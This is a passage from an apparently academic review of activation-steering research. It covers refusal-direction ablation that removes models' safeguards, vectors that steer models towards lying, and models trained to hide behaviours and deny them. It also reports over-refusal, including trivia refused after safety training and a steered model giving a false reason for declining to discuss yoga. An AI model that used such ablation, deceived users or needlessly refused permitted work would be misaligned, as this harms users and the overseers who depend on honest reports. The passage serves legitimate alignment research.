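Self-correction looks more like a contest, because the model returns to the question while the steering vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In the probability example, they strengthened a feature for body positions in Llama-3.3-70B. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The correction was incomplete,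 since the new explanation mentioned Snell's law, which is from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and 3.8% of the steered replies had a restart that improved the answer. In the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, fewer than 1% of steered replies had a restart that improved the answer. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These figures count only restarts that the model announced, so they miss any silent recovery.

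McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features involved by comparing the model's activations on replies paired with the right question and on the same replies paired with the wrong one. Ablating these features reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were equally active did not reduce successful restarts. About half of the 26 features were more active on off-topic text and the rest were not, but ablating either group reduced recoveries, so the features are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

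A model can restart its answer without detecting the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginning of a steered reply and let it continue. It restarted 7.0 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction, and the vector mainly made the correction harder to complete.

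It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a relevance scale, steered replies scored 8.7 with no help and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage written without steering. Text written after the model corrected itself scored 54.5. This higher score suggests that the correction does more than supply on-topic words, but the gap is probably larger than the real effect. A recovery is by definition a reply that improved, so McKenzie and colleagues were partly scoring text selected for its success.

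A model can detect an added vector and still be steered by it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some open models can detect added vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to do this, and the best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not in its training. But in all five models they steered towards wrong answers, the training made steering succeed more often, by 4 to 25 points.

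McKenzie and colleagues used vectors for irrelevant topics and did not test honesty or refusal, so their rates don't show how often a model would correct a lie or resume refusing while a vector was still active.

### Simpler explanations

Token-by-token sampling can mix two behaviours even when no signals in the model conflict. Suppose a single control makes refusing and helping equally likely at the start of each of five sentences. If the five choices were independent, only 2 of the 32 possible replies would be consistent. In practice each sentence depends on those before it, so mixed replies are less common, but some would still occur. If they were just as common when the model always picked its most probable token, random sampling could not be the cause. *Beyond a Single Direction* used this setting, so sampling does not explain its intermediate compliance rates.

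A model's **commitment to early words** can make its reply contradict its current internal state. This may explain part of the result that Finlayson and colleagues got by steering a single token. The test suggested for that result also works here. A researcher replaces the early words but keeps their activations, and if the contradiction remains, the words did not cause it. By contrast, text alone was enough to produce the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B.

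If a vector is applied at only some positions, the reply may change course when the vector is switched off. The 50-token experiment on deception has this limitation. If mixed replies also appear with the same vector active at every token, as the self-corrections did, they need another explanation. In other cases, a researcher can test this by moving the point where steering stops. If the change of course does not move with it, the timing of the vector is not responsible.

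**Judge error** can make a reply look mixed when it isn't, or hide that it is. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately flawed so that it is harmless, which a judge could easily score as compliance. For *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the researchers read a sample of steered replies by hand, because a classifier based on opening words could miss indirect refusals. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge for silent recoveries, but dropped it after a person gave an average of 3.3 to replies the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10. Judge error is an unlikely explanation if a second, blind judge marks the same changes of course.

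Damaged text can look like a change of mind or like resistance to steering. Before Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect steering, 55% of its replies at the highest steering strength were incoherent. Those replies did not contain the intended wrong answer, so the untrained model seemed more resistant than it was. Cox and colleagues found that vectors at right angles to the answer direction eventually flipped about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. We can rule out damage as the cause of mixed replies if both parts of each reply are coherent and random vectors that disturb the model equally produce far fewer such replies.

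A mixed reply that passes all these tests could still come from a single control whose value changes partway through. To show that two signals compete, researchers need to find both at the point where the reply changes course. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* comes close to this in reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. A probe trained to predict refusal gave high scores throughout the reasoning, then much lower scores at the last few tokens before the answer. In models with stronger safety training, the scores fell little or not at all.

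The researchers traced the fall in the refusal score to a few attention heads. Ablating about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%, which suggests that other parts of the model were suppressing a refusal signal. The probe is less convincing evidence than the ablation. It was trained to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat, so its high scores may partly reflect a harmful topic instead of a tendency to refuse. The ablation result does not depend on what the probe measures, though incoherent replies would also have lowered the harmful rate.

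## Whether honesty and refusal move together

A vector that changes refusal should barely affect honesty under the single-control view, but should change both under the character view. Experiments have found links between refusal and truthfulness, though the tests themselves may produce some of these links.

### Truthfulness after refusal ablation

The best-known link between honesty and refusal is a side result of Arditi and colleagues. They edited the weights of their 13 chat models so that no block could write along the refusal direction, which has the same effect as ablating that direction everywhere, and ran standard tests on each model before and after. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% before and 79.8% after. On TruthfulQA, its score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and Yi 34B's fell from 55.4% to 51.9%.

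TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points (3.2 on average), while MMLU scores fell by only 0.5 on average. Chance is a hard way to explain a fall in all 13 models, though it could explain a one-point fall in one of them. Within every model family, the larger models lost fewer points.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The benchmark has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and models with and without safeguards may well answer such questions differently. They add that Yang and colleagues (2023) saw TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards. In their own example, Llama-3 8B was asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model rejected the premise. The edited model conceded that there was no definitive proof, then listed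 reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as fear of panic.

The example fits their explanation only in part. The original model objected to a false premise rather than refusing to discuss UFOs, and the edited model largely stopped objecting. If ablation weakens a general readiness to object, honesty and refusal are linked in the model itself, and the link would also appear on subjects unrelated to safety. One reply from the edited Llama-3 70B is evidence against this. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the model said it was happy to help and then corrected the user. Scores for each category would be more informative than single replies, but Arditi and colleagues give only the overall scores.

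Lost refusals cannot directly explain the fall in TruthfulQA scores, because the multiple-choice test gives the model no opportunity to refuse. Ablation must have changed which answers the models preferred. Some of that change is unrelated to refusal, since the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained did less damage to truthfulness. General damage probably contributed in Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on mathematical word problems and only 3.7 on TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 13 models, however, every change on the other tests was within noise.

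### A false reason for refusing

Adding the refusal direction can also make a model say false things. The steered Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, writing that it was unable to because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". This was false, since the unsteered model had listed benefits such as better flexibility and less back pain. The danger is also a poor reason for withholding the list.

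Whether the reply is dishonest depends on whether the steered model represented yoga as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that a harmfulness vector made models judge harmless requests harmful, while a refusal vector generally did not. If the vector added to Gemma changed the model's judgement of harm, the model was sincere but wrong. If the vector only pushed the model towards refusing, the model made up a reason for a refusal it had already begun. This second explanation is plausible, since a reply that opens with "I am unable" is likely to continue with a reason. A researcher could test this by asking the steered model, in a separate conversation, whether advice on yoga is dangerous.

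Neither of the usual scores would detect this problem. A refusal score counts the yoga reply as a success for the vector, and a multiple-choice test of truthfulness doesn't require the model to explain a refusal. Anyone who steers a model towards refusal to make it safer should therefore also check whether the reasons it gives are true, because users may believe them.

### Steering against false answers

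In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured side effects in both directions. They steered three small chat models to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tested them on 17 datasets after each intervention. The datasets cover seven groups of behaviour: harmful compliance, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and what the researchers call epistemic integrity. The last group contains TruthfulQA and a test for "sneaking", or subtly shifting an opinion that a user has asked the model to reword.

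They compared five methods. One ablates the difference in means. Another also removes that component but resets it to its average on the contrasting prompts, which avoids pushing activations past the normal range. The other three add a vector, which they compute as a difference in means or by principal component analysis. For each intervention, the size of the side effects is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the datasets outside the target group)

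Because entanglement squares each change, gains and losses count equally. If four scores change by +8, −8, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √(128/4), or about 5.7. Entanglement therefore measures how much the vector changed the other scores, not whether the model became worse.

Side effects were largest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement. They exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were around 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. The largest single fall was 76%, on a social behaviour. These results exclude vectors that greatly change the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Refusal was also much easier than hallucination to steer without large side effects. The two best methods for making models answer harmful requests had an effect 4.5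 to 9.4 times as large as their side effects, whereas no method exceeded a ratio of 1.7 for hallucination.

Steering against hallucination did weaken refusal in one case. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting texts supplied in the prompt, and the model became partially jailbroken, more openly biased and less moral in its judgements. They had tried to limit side effects by applying the vector only to prompts whose activations resembled those of the target prompts. They do not know the cause.

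The vector may have encoded deference to the prompt. One of the three datasets used to make it contains texts that contradict well-known facts, and the model scores well by following the text. A model that defers more to its prompt would probably also be easier to talk into harmful answers. This is a guess, and the other two datasets count against it because they reward noticing that a text is inconsistent or does not contain the answer. If it is right, the experiment shows a trade-off between deference and safety but provides little evidence about truthfulness, since an answer that faithfully repeats a false text is false.

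Deference might also explain why ablating the refusal direction made models more honest by one measure and less honest by another. Ablation reduced sneaking in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, meaning the models distorted users' opinions less often, but Arditi and colleagues had found that it made models less truthful on TruthfulQA. Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. A more deferential model would agree with users too often, accept more popular falsehoods and leave users' opinions as they wrote them. Siu and colleagues did not test this idea, and the flat-Earth reply does not fit it well.

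The results fit the character view less well. Steering towards harmful compliance severely damaged moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affected it in Qwen-2.5-7B. If ablating refusal made a model adopt a villainous character, moral judgement should have suffered in both models.

### Declining from ignorance and declining for safety

An honest model sometimes has to decline harmless questions because it does not know the answer. If it uses the same mechanism to decline harmful requests, steering refusal should change how often it admits ignorance. Two studies from 2026 compare the activation directions linked to different reasons for declining, and their results seem to contradict each other.

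*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses 213 sets of four matched questions. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, a neighbour, the Library of Congress or the building's management office. A model should decline the first because no such number exists and the second because it is private, and answer the other two. Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable questions from those on the matched questions it should decline gives one direction for ignorance and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in three models and in copies that the researchers had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal.

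The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. These values follow from the cosine similarity alone, and they make the overlap look more complete than it is. Even two perpendicular directions, which share nothing, would each have a component of 0.71 along their halfway line.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised ignorance refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers conclude that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that the ignorance probe partly learned to detect made-up names, which doesn't help it recognise a request for a neighbour's number.

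In the last layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words on the ignorance side, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers infer that a model first commits to refusing and later adds the reason.

The study's steering tests give better evidence that both directions cause refusal than that the parts specific to each determine the reason given. Adding either direction made the models refuse questions they normally answered, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to ignorance made the model say it lacked information, and adding the part specific to safety made it cite safety concerns. But the study shows this change of reason on only one matched pair of questions, and the phrase list it uses to count refusals cannot distinguish between reasons.

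Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguity as a third reason to decline, alongside ignorance and safety. The two prompts in each of their pairs share a template and differ in a single phrase. For ignorance, one pair asks who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice and who wrote Starlight Reverie, a novel that does not exist. They used 64 pairs per reason to compute a direction for each in Qwen3-4B. The cosine similarities were 0.19 for ignorance and safety, 0.16 for ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Random directions in this model typically have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but larger than chance.

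Even so, in the middle layers, subtracting the safety direction also made the model less likely to decline questions about things that do not exist. Subtracting the ambiguity direction did the same but did not change safety refusals. Random vectors of equal size had no clear effect, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

The model's stated reasoning changed too. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in a film that has no such character, the unsteered model wrote that it did not recall the name. With the safety direction subtracted, it named an actress who does not exist and wrote that it had verified the casting. Adding the ambiguity direction, by contrast, improved the answer to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model confidently answered 1940, while the steered model asked which bill the user meant.

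These are single examples, because the judge recorded only whether the model declined. But a question about something that does not exist has no correct answer, so fewer refusals on such questions mean more invented facts, unless the extra replies were gibberish.

Much of the gap between cosines of 0.7 and 0.2 probably comes from how the researchers chose their questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* kept only sets in which every model declined the two questions it should decline and answered the other two, so each of its directions reflects the act of declining as well as the content of the questions. Itai and colleagues chose questions by content, and unsteered Qwen3-4B declined all the harmful requests but not all the ambiguous or unanswerable questions. If two directions share a declining part of length s and each also has its own content part of length 1, with all three parts perpendicular,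 their cosine similarity is s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.2 for s = 0.5 and 0.74 for s = 1.7.

Itai and colleagues also compared directions from three different layers, while *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* reports the layer with the highest similarity. Neither similarity score measures how much of their mechanism the two kinds of refusal share. The effects of steering are better evidence of that.

Training provides a further test. While preparing its models, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* also trained copies on only one kind of refusal. The table shows how often each model refused ordinary trivia questions, and how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

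| Model | Trivia refused, original | Trivia refused, after safety training | Dangerous-sounding refused, original | Dangerous-sounding refused, after ignorance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% | 41.9% | 82.8% | 68.6% |

Safety training made all three models refuse more trivia questions. In Llama-3-8B, nearly all the extra refusals replaced correct answers, which fell from 63.1% to 48.5%, while wrong answers fell by less than a percentage point. Training the models to admit ignorance made two of the three refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

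A single threshold for refusing does not explain these results, because safety training that aims to prevent needless refusals cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of dangerous-sounding questions from 26.4% to 12.4% but nearly doubled its refusals of trivia questions. Damage to the model's general abilities may explain some of the trivia refusals, since the training also lowered MMLU scores by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and 14.5 in Gemma-2-9B.

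### What harmless factual questions can show

Three explanations for the link between refusal and truthfulness remain. The model may use the same mechanisms to decline and to object, the test questions may be close to subjects it refuses to discuss, or the edit may just disrupt the model generally. These explanations predict different results when a researcher weakens refusal and then asks the model factual questions.

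| Question | Shared machinery | Neighbouring subjects | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? | No change | No change | Slightly more errors |
| Who wrote Starlight Reverie? | More invented authors | No change | More invented authors, but no more than with random vectors |
| Why does the government lie about UFOs? | More false answers | More false answers | More false answers, but no more than with random vectors |

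The stable MMLU scores fit the first row and are evidence against general disturbance in most of the models. They don't help distinguish the other two explanations, because every MMLU question has a right answer among the options, so the model has no reason to decline or object. The fall in TruthfulQA scores doesn't distinguish them either if it came mainly from questions like the one about UFOs, where both explanations predict more false answers.

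Questions about things that do not exist are the most useful test of whether honesty and refusal move together. Steering Qwen3-4B with a direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions changed its answers about a film's cast, which has nothing to do with safety, while random vectors did not. This is good evidence, though from one small model, that refusing harmful requests and declining to answer such questions share some machinery. Neighbouring subjects in TruthfulQA could also contribute to the link between honesty and refusal. Disturbance to the model probably explains some of the other side effects, such as steering against hallucination shifting Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

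Shared machinery for declining does not imply a shared control for honesty, and none of these four studies compares what a model states with what it represents as true, as MASK does. Even that comparison could mislead after refusal ablation, because MASK scores a model by the share of its replies that are not lies, so evasions raise the score. Suppose a model tells the truth in 30% of cases, lies in 40% and evades in 30%, for a score of 60%. If ablating refusal turned half of the evasions into true statements and half into lies, the model would lie in 55% of cases and its score would fall to 45%. Yet the share of true statements among replies that make a claim would rise slightly, from 43% to 45%. Testing whether refusal ablation makes a model less honest would therefore require reporting true statements, lies and evasions separately.

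## Whether steering reaches deception the model was not told to commit

Most of the honesty experiments described so far began by telling the model to lie. When Zou and colleagues got a lying model to name Mount Everest again, the vector may have restored honesty, or it may only have weakened the instruction to lie, which anyone who controls the prompt could delete. In strategic deception, a model misleads someone to serve a goal, usually without being told to, so a vector that works only on instructed lies would be little use against it.

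A model can lie because it was told to, because of an incentive such as a threat, because it is playing a game whose rules reward misleading the other players, or because training has built concealment into its weights. The later causes in this list leave less in the prompt for a steering vector to cancel, so success against them is better evidence that the vector acts on deception itself. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested a single honesty vector on lies with almost all of these causes.

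### Admitting a mistake or hiding it

The steering vector comes from 50 self-report scenarios. In each, the system prompt (the text a developer places before the conversation) gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made in an earlier session, such as overlooking a security hole while reviewing code. The person affected then asks about it. Each prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether the closing instruction tells the model to report truthfully or to deflect. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, writes its own reply to each version. Leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest, so a model can't score well by changing the subject.

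Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression probe to tell honest replies from deflecting ones. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering along a probe direction is risky, but the choice of direction made little difference here because the probe direction was close to the difference in means (average cosine similarity 0.94). The probe also gives a boundary value m between the honest and dishonest sides.

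Let v be the honesty direction, with length one, and let ρ be the dot product of a token's activation h with v. Among honest replies, ρ has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and d is the gap between the honest and dishonest means. The three steering rules are:

- **Fixed addition:** h' = h + αd·v, for every token.
- **Shift to a target:** h' = h + (μ + ασ − ρ)·v, only where ρ < m.
- **Reflection:** h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v, only where ρ < m.

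Target shift and reflection resemble the activation capping of Lu and colleagues in that they leave alone any token already on the right side. Suppose honest replies average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest ones average 2, and the boundary is 4. Three tokens then move as follows:

| Token's starting value of ρ | Fixed addition, α = 1 | Shift to a target, α = 2 | Reflection, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
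| 1 (clearly dishonest side) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.5 (just below the boundary) | 7.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 7 (honest side) | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The middle row matters most for side effects, because reflection barely moves a token near the boundary, while the target shift moves it the whole way. The strengths used for honesty on Llama were much larger than those in the example: 4 for fixed addition, 36 for the target shift and 4 for reflection. They would take the middle token from 3.5 to 19.5, 24 and 7.5 respectively.

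A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios. The unsteered model averaged 93 when told to be truthful and 24 when told to deflect. The table shows the effect of steering at layer 26 of 80 while the model was still told to deflect, and the resulting loss in its general abilities.

| Steering rule | Honesty, all tokens steered | Honesty, only the reply steered | MMLU (general knowledge) | How often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests |
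|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 82.2% | 50% by definition |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 38 | about 69% | about 9% |
| Shift to a target | 77 | 42 | 65.8% | about 9% |
| Reflection | 62 | 42 | 78.9% | about 42% |

Steering only the reply produced 14 to 18 points of the large honesty gains. Most of the gain depended on also steering the prompt, including the sentence that told the model to deflect. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens its influence before the model starts writing. If so, much of the vector's success on instructed lies comes from weakening the instruction, and the later tests need to rule out that explanation.

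The capability figures also qualify the paper's title. Fixed addition lowered MMLU scores by about 13 points, and the target shift lowered them by about 16. The target shift lowers Llama's score because ordinary text, such as an exam question, often falls below the honesty boundary, so the method changes activations that needed no correction. This doesn't mean the model is answering dishonestly, because a probe trained only on confessions and cover-ups has to put unrelated text on one side of the boundary or the other. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target shift changed MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points, so the loss depends on the model.

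Longer conversations gave similar results. In 20 scenarios, a second copy of the model questioned the first over five turns about a failure with several parts, such as a cheating device for emissions tests. The model stayed honest under all three steering rules. It repeated itself most under fixed addition, and under reflection it repeated itself about as much as the honest model did.

### Pressure and threats

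MASK includes both incentives and instructions to deceive. Of the six kinds of scenario that Góral and colleagues list, some put the model in a situation that favours a falsehood, while others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to write misinformation outright. With the same vector and settings, Herbster and colleagues raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target shift, 77.1% with fixed addition and 75.5% with reflection. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The gains were largest when the model only had to state a fact that it knew or that was in the prompt, and smaller when it was pressured to make up statistics.

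Reflection's 75.5% is the most reliable figure for Llama. Ren and colleagues don't count a case as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, so a model that is also steered while answering the belief questions could score as more honest just by losing general knowledge. Reflection lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points, so lost knowledge can't explain much of its 22-point gain.

Smith and colleagues point out that MASK checks only one statement per scenario, such as whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building, and models often lie about something else. When they read replies that MASK had labelled honest but in which a general judge model had found lies, they often agreed with the judge. They consider this less of a problem for comparing how often different models lie, which is closer to what a steering experiment does. But a steering vector might still correct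 the statement MASK checks and leave the rest of the reply misleading.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, steered reasoning models towards deception using a direction derived from a threat. In the system prompt, they warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would keep running if it lied. They then asked yes-or-no questions based on 5,497 statements about cities, animals, inventions and other topics. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, both with the threat and with a neutral prompt, and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to one direction. They added that direction under a neutral prompt to try to make the model lie without the threat.

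They report a 40% success rate at inducing deception that suited the context without an explicit prompt, and 89% accuracy at detecting deception from activations. They call a reply strategically deceptive only if the reasoning acknowledges the truth, chooses to depart from it and gives a goal that the lie serves. But in the true-or-false experiment they scored the answers against a key, which doesn't distinguish a lie from a wrong guess. Random guessing would give a false answer half the time, so a 40% rate of false answers would not show deception by itself.

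A second experiment fits the definition better. The model played a professional who was secretly harming the user, such as a doctor who misdiagnoses patients on purpose, and the user asked a question that might expose this. Another model judged whether the reply was deceptive. The vectors may still represent more than deception, because the neutral version of the threat prompt also dropped a phrase saying that the user was unaware of what followed. Part of the difference could therefore reflect secrecy.

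A vector derived from uninstructed lies can also counter instructed ones. In *Caught and Corrected*, a self-published post, Glover of the company CapSen AI gave models a role and an inconvenient fact, such as a sales assistant whose product has a defect, and collected cases in which the model hid the fact unprompted. Steering with a difference-in-means vector from those cases overrode an explicit instruction to keep lying. Used as a probe, the same direction ranked deceptive text above honest text 84 to 97% of the time. Nobody had told the models to lie in the cases used to compute the vector, so it can't simply represent an instruction to deceive. The post is weaker evidence than a full paper would be, but the experiment is well chosen.

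Merrill and Srivastava's vector had a smaller effect on deception when only incentives encouraged it, but they applied the vector so briefly that the two results are hard to compare.

### Impostors who no longer win

The social game Among Us rewards deception without any instruction to deceive. Two secret impostors try to kill five crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting the impostors out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Among Us*) gave models only the rules, with no examples or suggested tactics, and the impostors came up with their own lies. In 2,054 games with 18 models, frontier reasoning models were much better than the others at deceiving but no better at detecting deception.

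They also tried to steer Llama-3.3-70B away from deception. To find features to steer with, they had a model answer trivia questions while pretending to be honest or dishonest, and picked the sparse autoencoder features that best separated the two. One feature, described as promoting honesty, detected deception well, ranking impostors' behaviour against crewmates' correctly 96.7% of the time. But steering with the top features didn't prevent deception. Weak steering left the impostors playing as before, and strong steering made them hallucinate.

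Herbster and colleagues used the same model and game a year later, applying their honesty vector only to the two impostors. Crewmates won 49% of games without steering, 80% with reflection steering and 95% with target-shift steering. Their win rate also rose in Qwen3.6-27B.

They argue that the change reflects honesty because these two rules restored it "without measurable capability loss". But in their own tests, Llama lost 16 points on MMLU under the target shift, and a judge rarely preferred its answers to the unsteered model's. An impostor that plays badly also loses, so the 95% figure mixes honesty with incompetence in unknown proportions. The 80% figure is better evidence. Steering the crewmates with the same vector would be a more useful control. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that crewmates almost never lie, so if steered crewmates started losing, the vector would be damaging their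 play.

Winning is also an indirect measure of honesty, because an impostor that stops killing or hardly speaks will lose without telling the truth. About 77% of the actions in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's data were not speech. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK honesty of 12 models that also process images with their win rates as impostors in a related game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as average. The researchers decline to claim that MASK honesty predicts an impostor's success. Counting steered impostors' false statements would be a simpler test than counting their wins.

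Everyone in the game knows that the impostors are supposed to lie, as in poker, so a model might bluff freely there and still be honest with a user. Although the prompt no longer explicitly tells the model to deceive, it still gives the model a role that amounts to permission.

### Concealment that comes from training

AuditBench contains models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigator, itself an AI agent, uses a set of tools to look for the behaviour, and one of these tools samples the model's replies under steering. Herbster and colleagues put their honesty vector into that tool and tested it on two groups of models that had also been trained to resist confessing. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases with their vector, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector.

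This is their strongest evidence that the vector does more than weaken an instruction, because the prompt contains no instruction to hide anything. They took the vector from the ordinary model, and it still worked after fine-tuning. The original vector failed on the same models, which counts against the idea that any steering would have made them confess, though they do not compare their vector with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusal, and a trained habit of not confessing may be just as easy to disrupt. An auditor would discover the hidden behaviour either way, but disrupting a habit of denial would not show that the vector makes a model honest.

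The vector could also represent a readiness to confess, which is narrower than honesty. In every training scenario, the honest reply admits a failure and the dishonest one hides it. A readiness to confess would also improve results on the tests involving self-reports, a caught impostor and a hidden behaviour. The gains on MASK suggest that the vector represents something broader, since much of that benchmark concerns plain facts. A researcher could check by asking a steered model about mistakes it did not make, or by running the investigator on models with nothing to hide. False confessions would mean that the vector increases admissions whether or not they are true.

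Fine-tuning on risky financial advice also produced emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B. The model gave misaligned replies to 40.7% of general questions, up from zero, and its honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty vector, again taken from the model before this training, raised honesty to 79.4% with the target shift and 74.6% with reflection. Both scores are well above the 56.3% measured before fine-tuning and close to what the vector achieved on the original model. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the ordinary lying that MASK provokes, since the fine-tuning had lowered honesty by only about 10 points.

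Misaligned replies on general questions fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Soligo and colleagues found that emergent misalignment seems to share a common direction across training sets, but here pushing towards honesty undid only part of it. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their result supports only the weaker claim that the old vector still has a useful component along whatever direction the fine-tuned model uses.

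Steering did much worse in a larger comparison that Anthropic ran in 2025 on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning a model to answer honestly, on data unrelated to the tests, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Honesty steering vectors did worse than these simpler methods. Herbster and colleagues put the reduction in dishonesty from steering at 15% in that study, compared with 60% in their own on MASK.

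If every reply that isn't honest counts as dishonest, a 15% reduction in dishonesty would have raised honesty in Anthropic's test from 27% to about 38%. Fine-tuning alone cut dishonesty by 34%, and fine-tuning with prompting cut it by 52%. The 60% from Herbster and colleagues is higher than these figures, but it comes from a different benchmark, where the unsteered model was already honest more than half the time. They compare their vector with an unsteered model, not with fine-tuning or prompting on the same questions, so their result doesn't show that steering beats either.

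Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier lie-detector results, good or bad, hard to interpret. Steering results have the same problem. If training has changed what a model represents as true, an honesty vector cannot bring out a hidden true belief, and a null result is weak evidence against the vector. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, and honesty vectors should be tried on those too.

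### Vectors, layers and the gap between the results

Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier work to better training data for the vector and to a search for the right layer. Several results support the claim about the layer. Honesty on self-reports peaked sharply around layer 26 in Llama-3.3-70B, about a third of the way through the network, and around layer 32 in Qwen3.6-27B, halfway through. A layer setting copied from one model to the other would therefore miss the peak. The best layer to steer was also not the one where honest and dishonest activations were furthest apart, which in Llama was near layer 32.

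*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) computed a dishonesty direction at each model's best layer for classification. The plan was to add it to the honest model, but an initial pilot produced negligible or inconsistent effects across the models. This may be partly because classification accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. The gains that Góral and colleagues got by spreading steering over many layers also suggest that placement matters.

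Better data plausibly helps, but this is less well tested. In the scenarios behind the successful vector, the paired prompts are identical up to the final instruction, so the difference between their activations contains little about topic. The replies are also the model's own, so the activations come from text it would write. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso started from trivia questions and a request to pretend, and a feature that responds to pretending may be unrelated to the lies an impostor tells. Goel and colleagues' work on similar-looking features raises the same concern.

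The experiments change too many things at once to settle this question. AuditBench comes closest to a fair comparison because the old and new honesty vectors were tested on the same kinds of target models, but the new tool also used new steering rules. Herbster and colleagues credit both the vector and the rules. On self-reports, the position of the steering mattered more than the choice of rule. Steering the prompt as well as the reply added 35 points under the target shift. An earlier study that steered only the reply could therefore have found a modest effect even with an excellent vector.

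A simple test would be to apply the original AuditBench vector, the new vector and a random one at both the old and new layers, with and without steering the prompt. If the old vector did well at the new layer, layer choice would explain most of the gap. If only the new vector worked, and it did so at both layers, the difference would come mostly from the data used to build it. Running the same test on Anthropic's 32 models would show whether a well-made vector can match fine-tuning, which none of these studies tested.

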